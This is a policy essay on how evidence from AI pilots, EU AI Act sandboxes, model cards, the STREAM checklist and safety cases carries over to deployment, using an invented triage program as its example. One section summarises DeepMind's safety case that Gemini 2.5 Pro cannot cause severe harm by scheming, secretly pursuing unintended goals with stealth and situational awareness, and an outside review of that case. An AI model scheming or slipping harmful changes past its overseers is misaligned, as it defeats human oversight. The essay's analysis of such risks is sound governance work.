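An alarm set at 15 failures goes off only after 15 failures have happened. This is acceptable if each failure is a badly worded letter that somebody can correct. If each is a death, the developer should act on the first confirmed case, but even then one person has died. Failures may also go unnoticed for a long time. If AI harms took as long to appear as the drug risks that Downing and colleagues counted, the developer would have replaced the system several times before anyone noticed them.

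For some harms, surveillance after release may come too late to be useful. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first incident could be catastrophic. Developers also can't withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Surveillance may still reveal earlier signs, such as attempts to bypass safeguards, but the evidence that the safeguards are strong enough has to exist before release.

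The main argument for relying on surveillance anyway is that no affordable trial can rule out every rare harm, and waiting also harms people. Accelerated approval exists because some patients would die before a larger trial finished. This is a good reason to release a product to people who could benefit greatly while collecting more evidence, but a weaker reason to skip a feasible test for a severe and permanent harm, especially when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

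It also depends on the later evidence arriving. A company that can already sell its product has less reason to hurry, and more than half of the drug trials described above were late. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue time-limited clearances for AI devices, which would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data. Delay would then hurt the company, but hospitals could also lose a tool they had come to depend on. To make the deadline credible, a regulator would have to require hospitals to keep a way of working without the device until the data arrived.

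## What legal weight does a completed sandbox or pilot carry?

Regulators also have to decide how much credit to give a company for supervised testing it has finished. If they give none, later assessors repeat the work and companies have less reason to test under supervision. But too much credit can let a company use a test of one version to help sell another.

### Two documents under the EU's AI Act

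Under Article 57(7) of the AI Act, a company that finishes a sandbox project can ask the supervising authority for written proof of the activities it carried out successfully. The authority also provides an exit report covering the activities, their results and what the participants learned.

The company may use both documents in its conformity assessment, or later if an authority investigates the product. Market surveillance authorities police products on sale, and notified bodies are independent organisations that assess some products before sale. Article 57(7), which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, requires both kinds of assessor to take the documents "positively into account" and so speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This wording leaves assessors a lot of freedom. One notified body might accept the sandbox's findings on record-keeping without rechecking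 them, while another might read the exit report and still check everything as usual.

The benefit also depends on who assesses the system. A notified body usually checks a medical device that contains AI. But among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring and education, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, as a recital in the 2026 amendments (EUR-Lex) indicates. The maker of a hiring program assesses its own product, so there is no outside assessment for an exit report to speed up. The report becomes useful if a market surveillance authority later questions whether the program complies.

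Participants have stronger protection during the project, when authorities can't fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company is still liable for harm to other people.

### What the two documents must contain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft from December 2025, set out the contents in more detail:

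| | Written proof | Exit report |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The types of development, training, validation or testing successfully carried out, and the sector | The same |
| Law | The legal requirements examined | The same, plus the main legal questions and how the participants resolved them |
| Outcome | Whether the company completed the project | The same, plus lessons and good practices for similar cases |
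| Serious incidents | Not required | A record of any that occurred |
| Deadline | None | Two months after the company's participation ends |

The draft does not require the exit report to state the system's version, the test conditions or the error rate. If the invented program that sorts patients' messages had gone through a sandbox, its exit report could meet the draft's requirements by stating that the company tested the program in two clinics, that the authority examined the rules on human oversight, and that the project finished without a serious incident. A hospital reading it would not learn that the clinics used release 2.3, or that the program and the nurse disagreed on 60 of 1,000 messages.

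An authority could still include facts such as error rates, because Article 57(7) requires the exit report to cover "results", which can reasonably include them. But the draft describes the report as a tool for regulatory learning, meaning that it should help authorities and other companies understand how the law applies to new products. Legal questions matter more than error rates for that purpose. That is a problem because the company may also use the report as evidence about a particular system.

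More detailed records should exist elsewhere, because the sandbox plan has to describe the system, the project's aims and any testing in real-world conditions, and the sandbox authority has to keep records of what happened. Under the draft, a market surveillance authority that investigates a product after release can ask the sandbox authority for more information. The draft gives notified bodies no similar right, although they need the details before the product goes on sale, so they would have to get them from the company.

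### Unfavourable results

Written proof covers only activities that went well. The clearest sign of trouble it could contain would be a statement that the company did not complete the project, perhaps because the authority stopped the tests over a health risk that nobody could reduce. A completed project with poor results would look much like one with good results.

The public may never see the exit report either. It can be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. Even the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, need the company's agreement to read it. Companies with poor results have little reason to agree, so the published reports could become as one-sided as the published antidepressant trials.

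The draft partly deals with this by letting authorities publish key findings that aren't confidential. In March 2026 the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, asked the Commission to clarify whether authorities could publish these findings only when the company had refused to publish the whole exit report. If authorities may publish findings from every project, readers can compare the successes with the failures. Authorities also have to produce annual reports, which could at least include the number of projects that started and finished.

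### The final regulation and the new dates

The Commission adopted the final version, Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, includes its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) in *KI-forordningen* (2026). The recitals keep the draft's position that leaving a sandbox is not an approval and gives no presumption of conformity, so authorities don't have to assume that the system meets the Act's requirements.

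The Commission did change other passages. In the draft's recitals, it asked authorities to "take into account" common templates from the Board. In the final recitals, it asks them to apply the templates and to adjust them only where strictly necessary. A template with boxes for the version, the test conditions and the error rate would therefore make exit reports much more usable as evidence. The contents in the table come from the draft's articles, so a company that enters a sandbox now should check them against the adopted articles.

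The draft encouraged companies to talk to a notified body during a sandbox project. The final recitals still allow notified bodies to take part, but add that this should not compromise their tasks. An assessor who has watched the tests knows much more than one who reads about them afterwards, but may find it harder to reject a product they helped shape.

The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, gave countries another year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. The original deadline was the same day the main high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules now start for uses such as hiring four months after the new sandbox deadline, and for AI in regulated products a year after it.

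A company that applies to a new sandbox on 2 August 2027 will have only four months before the rules for hiring programs apply on 2 December. The European Commission's *Article 58* gives authorities up to three months to answer an application, so the company might not hear back until 2 November. Even if its project took only a week, the exit report could arrive in January. Countries can avoid this by opening their sandboxes early, and makers of regulated products have enough time either way.

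### Should a completed sandbox give a presumption of conformity?

Under a presumption of conformity, authorities treat a system as meeting a legal requirement unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Under the AI Act, companies get this presumption by following harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Few of these standards exist. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had since appeared.

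This delay strengthens the case for giving sandbox participants a presumption. A small company may spend months in a sandbox and show the authority its product's weaknesses, and then find that a notified body takes a different view of the same legal question. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, presents the exit report as a way to speed up market access, especially for small companies and start-ups. Without a presumption, the company can't know how much time the sandbox will save, and it may decide to spend its money on a good lawyer instead.

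The argument for holding other authorities to a conclusion reached in a sandbox or pilot is strongest for legal questions whose answers don't depend on the software version. For example, if one authority has concluded that a product is not high-risk, others can reasonably be held to that answer unless the product's purpose changes or the company left out important facts. The argument is much weaker for safety and accuracy, which can change with every version. Limiting a presumption to the tested version would require the exit report to identify that version.

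Differences between national sandboxes are another reason for caution. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have fewer resources than others, and that companies might deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes. These differences matter more because Article 58 requires the Commission's rules to ensure that participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU. That requirement is reasonable, since a company should not have to repeat a sandbox in every country where it sells. But if participation also brought a presumption, a company could gain a legal advantage across the EU by using the least stringent sandbox. The common criteria and templates in the final regulation should reduce these differences, though small authorities may still have too few engineers.

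EU governments have since agreed common principles for all sandboxes, not only those for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argued that the Commission's proposal for these principles could help build a shared European culture of innovation. The principles are a recommendation, so they don't give an AI exit report any more legal force.

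A certificate can also mislead people who don't know about the presumption of conformity. A hospital manager who reads in a brochure that a product "completed the national AI sandbox" may take this as official approval. Acceptance into a sandbox shows little about safety. Under the draft, authorities were to select projects for their legal difficulties, value for regulatory learning, public benefit, maturity and economic viability, and novelty. An unusually risky product could do well on several of these criteria. The manager is unlikely to see the recital stating that no approval is given, so the written proof should state prominently that the authority has not approved the system.

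On balance, the EU is right to withhold a general presumption of conformity as long as exit reports can omit which version was tested and what the results were. A narrower presumption, covering only legal questions that an authority has answered, would give companies something definite to rely on without implying that their systems work well.

### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real cases without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, it submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The digital omnibus widened access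 to this kind of testing, and Digital Policy Alert lists the change as applicable from 2 August 2026.

When the test ends, the company has to report the final outcomes to the authority, but it receives no written proof or exit report. It can put the results in its technical documentation, where an assessor will treat them like any other evidence from the company. This route suits a company that already understands the law and mainly needs data.

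The safeguards for participants also limit what the results show, because the test covers only volunteers and decisions that staff can reverse. If an employer later uses the program for everyone, job applicants may be unable to refuse it or have its decisions reversed.

### Pilots in the United States

For American federal agencies, by contrast, a pilot is a temporary exemption. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine whether someone receives a public benefit. They include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency could run a pilot without meeting all of them if the pilot was small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certified and tracked it. The agency still had to follow the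 practices where practicable and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part.

The exemption covers only the pilot. To keep using the system for high-impact decisions afterward, an agency must meet the minimum practices or obtain a waiver. A successful pilot therefore has no legal weight of its own, but its data can support the testing and the impact assessment. Under the memorandum, testing should reflect the outcomes an agency expects in real use. An agency that ran its pilot with volunteers and extra staff would need to explain why the results should hold without them.

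Utah's sandbox law, passed in 2024, also grants temporary exemptions, but to private companies. A company signs an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules or reduce penalties for up to 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length. The AI prescription renewal pilot runs under such an agreement. When an agreement expires, the ordinary rules apply again, however good the results were. If those rules forbid the service, the company has to stop or persuade the legislature to change them.

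The office reports its findings to the legislature and can recommend new laws, so a completed pilot in Utah matters most as an argument for legislation. An exit report covers a single product, but a law that allowed AI to renew prescriptions would apply to every company, even though the evidence would come from one company's program, its list of drugs and the doctors who checked it. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring each new program to pass the same stages of review before it works alone.

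## What should the record handed on contain?

Legislators can judge how far a pilot's results apply to other programs only if they know exactly what the pilot tested. Hospitals and assessors need the same details about the product they are considering. Several existing formats preserve part of this information:

| Format | What it preserves best | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's design, purpose and headline scores | Unsuitable uses and test methods |
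| System card | Safety tests and safeguards | Results that would overturn the conclusions |
| STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests | The exact version, test method and uncertainty | Supervision during use and expected failure rates |
| Safety case | The reasons why the evidence supports the claim | Limits on where and for how long the claim holds |

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe how it works, what it is for and how it scored in tests. A system card also covers the tools and safeguards around the model.

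Someone who plans to use a model in a new setting needs to know its limits more than its architecture. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90 per cent covered evaluation measures, but only about 60 per cent mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the results users got.

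### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 items for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would state the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test, the number of questions and the uncertainty. They would also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one invented example, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has that skill.

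*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM checklist. None of the three reports included an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific findings that would prove the conclusions wrong. The reports came out before STREAM, so later ones may be better.

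Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when asked to choose one correct answer, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers also needed to know that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

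Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave them out of the report if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement. Readers have to trust the independent body, but this is better than leaving the finding out altogether. A hospital using the system needs to know that a jailbreak exists and which safety claims it affects, but not how it works.

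STREAM, like medicine's CONSORT checklist, covers only how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmark tests, so a pilot's record also needs entries on supervision and use.

### How a safety case links claims to evidence

Test results alone don't explain why a system is safe enough to use. A safety case supplies the explanation by connecting a claim to its evidence through an argument. Google DeepMind published one about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend:

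| Part | DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming |
| Argument, first step | A model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation |
| Argument, second step | Gemini lacks at least one of these |
| Evidence | Earlier research and reasoning about threats for the first step, and test results for the second |

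With this structure, readers can work out what a new finding would change. If a later version of Gemini showed expert stealth but still lacked awareness of its situation, the claim could hold, but if it had both, the argument would fail. If a model could cause severe harm without either ability, the claim would lack support however well the tests went.

Keeping a safety case up to date therefore means checking which steps each change affects, then replacing the evidence for those steps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended more research on when and how developers should do this after release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since partly addressed this. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign the code must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. If one of those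 conditions occurs, they update the report and add a dated entry explaining what changed and why.

Under California's final rules for self-driving vehicles, companies must complete the required miles at each testing stage and prepare a structured safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and to the days on which the vehicles operate. Companies that modify a permit must meet further requirements for test miles, the safety case and other documents.

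A fixed list of what the record must contain is easier to enforce, but it can miss a change that nobody expected to matter, such as the new file format that caused the Toronto kidney model to fail. A developer can write a list that suits its product better, but may leave out inconvenient events. It makes sense to require a short list and let developers and reviewers add to it.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

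*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), published in April, describes a review by six people with experience in fields such as system safety and AI evaluation. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and relied mainly on its published documents. Several basic points remained unclear:

- whether DeepMind had used the case to make a release decision or meant it only as research
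- how much damage counted as "severe harm"
- whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- how long DeepMind expected the case to remain valid

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They then looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

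The CrowdStrike outage is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, so neither proves that a scheming model could get a harmful change past its overseers. But the outage shows that ordinary checks can let through a single change that does enormous damage, and DeepMind had offered little evidence that such checks would stop one. The reviewers found only a short comparison between overseeing AI and overseeing human employees.

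Reviewers of DeepMind's case judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities being tested on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The reviewers applied the standards for a release decision, so some of their criticism may be too harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough for outsiders to challenge.

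The reviewers want developers to state "what changes to the model or deployment would invalidate the case". This matters particularly for DeepMind's argument, which depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which customers want. A coding agent, for example, is more useful if it understands its software environment, so ordinary product improvements could gradually undermine the case.

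Developers may reasonably object that a full record would reveal trade secrets. The reviewers accept that some details should stay private, but they ask developers to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Most of the unclear points in DeepMind's case didn't involve secrets. For example, the company could define severe harm without revealing anything about how Gemini works.

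### Boundaries for each claim

One broad claim can combine several narrower ones that need different evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, first published in August 2026, gives the example of an employer whose program predicts how likely applicants are to stay for a year. Managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence, and the employer plans to reject low scorers automatically. That plan relies on the claims that the forecast is accurate, that it measures diligence, and that automatic rejection improves hiring. Tests on past employees support only the claim about accuracy, and only for people hired under the old process.

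The paper asks regulators to make companies state which model version, tools, tasks, people, languages and interfaces each claim covers, and show that their tests support the claim within those limits. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the company should reword or withdraw it. If the evidence is too thin, the company should collect more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the company should suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. If the evidence supports a limited use, regulators should permit only that use.

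A boundary that appears only in a technical document may not affect what staff do, so the developer should build it into the product where possible. For example, a program tested only in English could forward messages in other languages straight to a person.

### A minimum record for an invented program

A useful record needs at least eight entries. The table shows them for the program that sorts patients' messages by urgency, as it leaves its pilot at two clinics. Twenty other clinics now plan to use it without a nurse checking its ratings. The program and all the figures are invented.

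| Entry | Record for the invented program |
|---|---|
| Version identifier | Release 2.3, with the March instructions and settings, and a digital fingerprint of the files |
| Conditions | Two clinics, weekday messages in English. Nurses saw the program's rating before deciding on their own |
| Supervision and interventions | Nurses checked every rating and changed 60 of 1,000. They also sorted 100 messages after crashes. In a separate check, they caught 16 of 20 urgent messages deliberately marked as routine |
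| All results | 1,300 messages arrived. Staff removed 200 that were not in English. The program crashed on 100 of the 200 English messages with photos. Of the 1,000 messages it rated, nurses moved 10 from routine to urgent and 50 from urgent to routine, leaving 100 urgent in total. Its account could not send messages to patients. The company abandoned an earlier pilot of release 2.2 after 300 messages, with agreement on 255 |
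| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval for agreement: 92 to 95 per cent. This covers chance variation, not differences between clinics |
| Assumptions about the field | Weekday messages in English, 20 per cent of them urgent and 10 per cent with photos. Each kind of message is as hard for the program as it was in the pilot |
| Expected field rates | Per 1,000 ratings, about 24 urgent messages marked as routine (range 13 to 43). Crashes on 5 per cent of messages |
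| Events that cancel the claim | A new release or changed instructions, use at weekends or in another language, or more than 43 missed urgent messages in a monthly check of 1,000 |

The forecast of 24 missed urgent messages adjusts for the errors nurses overlooked and for the share of messages that are urgent at the new clinics. Nurses found 10 urgent messages that the program had marked as routine, but they caught only 80 per cent of the planted errors. The program therefore probably made about 12.5 such errors among roughly 102 urgent messages, a rate of 12 per cent. At the new clinics, 200 of every 1,000 messages are urgent, so at that rate the program would miss about 24 of them.

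During the pilot, two or three urgent messages per 1,000 got past both the program and the nurse. The expected number is now about ten times as high, because it rises fivefold when nobody checks the ratings and roughly doubles again because more messages are urgent. A manager who knew only about the 94 per cent agreement might approve the program, but after seeing this forecast might insist that a nurse still read everything marked as routine.

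The range of 13 to 43 is wide because the estimate depends on only 10 errors and 20 planted ones. The range allows for chance, but would be wrong if urgent messages from the new clinics were harder to recognise. Each month, as a check, nurses rate 1,000 random messages without seeing the program's answers. If the true rate were double the forecast, each check would have about a three in four chance of exceeding the limit.

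The abandoned pilot belongs in the record even though it tested an older release. Without it, readers would not know that the company had made at least two attempts before getting a good result. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises that evaluators who revise a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

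### Sorting the program's claims

| Claim from the pilot | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't send messages to patients | Carries over unchanged | It depends on the account's permissions, which stay the same |
| The program can mark an urgent message as routine | Carries over unchanged | The pilot produced real examples with this release |
| Nurses found that it missed 10 of 100 urgent messages | Carries over after adjustment, to about 24 missed per 1,000 messages | Nurses missed some errors, and the new clinics get more urgent messages |
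| It crashes on 9 per cent of English messages | Carries over after adjustment, to 5 per cent | Only messages with photos caused crashes, and the new clinics get fewer of them |
| Two or three urgent messages per 1,000 go unnoticed | Lapses | The nurses who caught most of the errors no longer check |
| It agrees with nurses 94 per cent of the time | Lapses as a forecast | The nurses had seen its ratings first, and the mix of messages has changed |
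| It can sort all of a clinic's messages | Lapses | Staff removed every message that was not in English |

The adjusted claims apply only to release 2.3. If the company installs release 2.4, the claims lapse until it has tested the new version, either under an agreed change plan or in a new assessment. The claim about sending messages might need only a quick check that the account's permissions have not changed.

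### The burden on small firms

A small firm should be able to afford to keep such a record, because most of the entries are facts that any firm running a careful pilot already has. McCaslin and colleagues found that many STREAM items need only a few sentences. The new work in this example is planting 20 errors and checking 1,000 messages a month. At one minute per message, the monthly check would take one nurse about 17 hours, or less than an hour per clinic if the 20 clinics shared it.

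The EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports. This is reasonable for background descriptions, but less so for known failures and the events that cancel a claim, because patients face the same risk whatever the size of the company. The amount of work should depend mainly on how much harm the system could do. The review of DeepMind's case took about four months of one person's full-time work, which would be excessive for a program that sorts routine office mail. A small firm that doesn't know a figure can write "unknown", which takes no extra work and warns the buyer.

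### Paperwork that reassures without informing

A company can fill in all eight entries and still not have good evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a completed template alone gives no assurance, and that its own proposal still needs testing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to give by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key.

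The expected field rate gives further protection because it can turn out to be wrong. A company could defend "suitable for clinical use" after almost any result, but a forecast of 24 missed urgent messages per 1,000 can be checked against the actual rate. Buyers could also ask how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. A company with a history of poor forecasts should have to collect more evidence before anyone relies on its next one.

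### Who holds the record and who can correct it

The developer has the logs and should keep the full record, but it should not have the only copy. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, officials relied heavily on the company's own recordings. California's new rules require a company to submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case with its permit application. The state reviews it and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

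The EU code gives the Commission's AI Office access to a developer's safety report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers must keep general model documentation for at least 10 years after release and normally supply it within 14 days to companies that build on the model. Long retention is useful because harms can take years to appear, and investigators will then need to know which version of software that changes every few months contributed to a decision.

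The medical regulator should keep a dated copy of the message-sorting program's record, and each clinic should receive a copy before it starts using the program. If no regulator oversees a product, the buyer could hold the second copy.

The people who know a fact best should supply it and be able to correct it. The nurses should confirm how often they intervened, because the company has a reason to undercount. Outside testers should be able to correct their own findings, and each clinic should report what share of its messages are urgent. The developer can correct its own entries, but every correction should leave the old figure visible and give the date and reason. Patients and staff should be able to add objections to the record without changing anyone else's entries.

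The developer should not be the only one who can cancel a claim, because it has the most to lose by cancelling. Each clinic should be able to stop using the program, and the regulator should be able to suspend it everywhere. Whoever cancels a claim should notify all clinics that hold the record, so they can recheck recent messages the program marked as routine.
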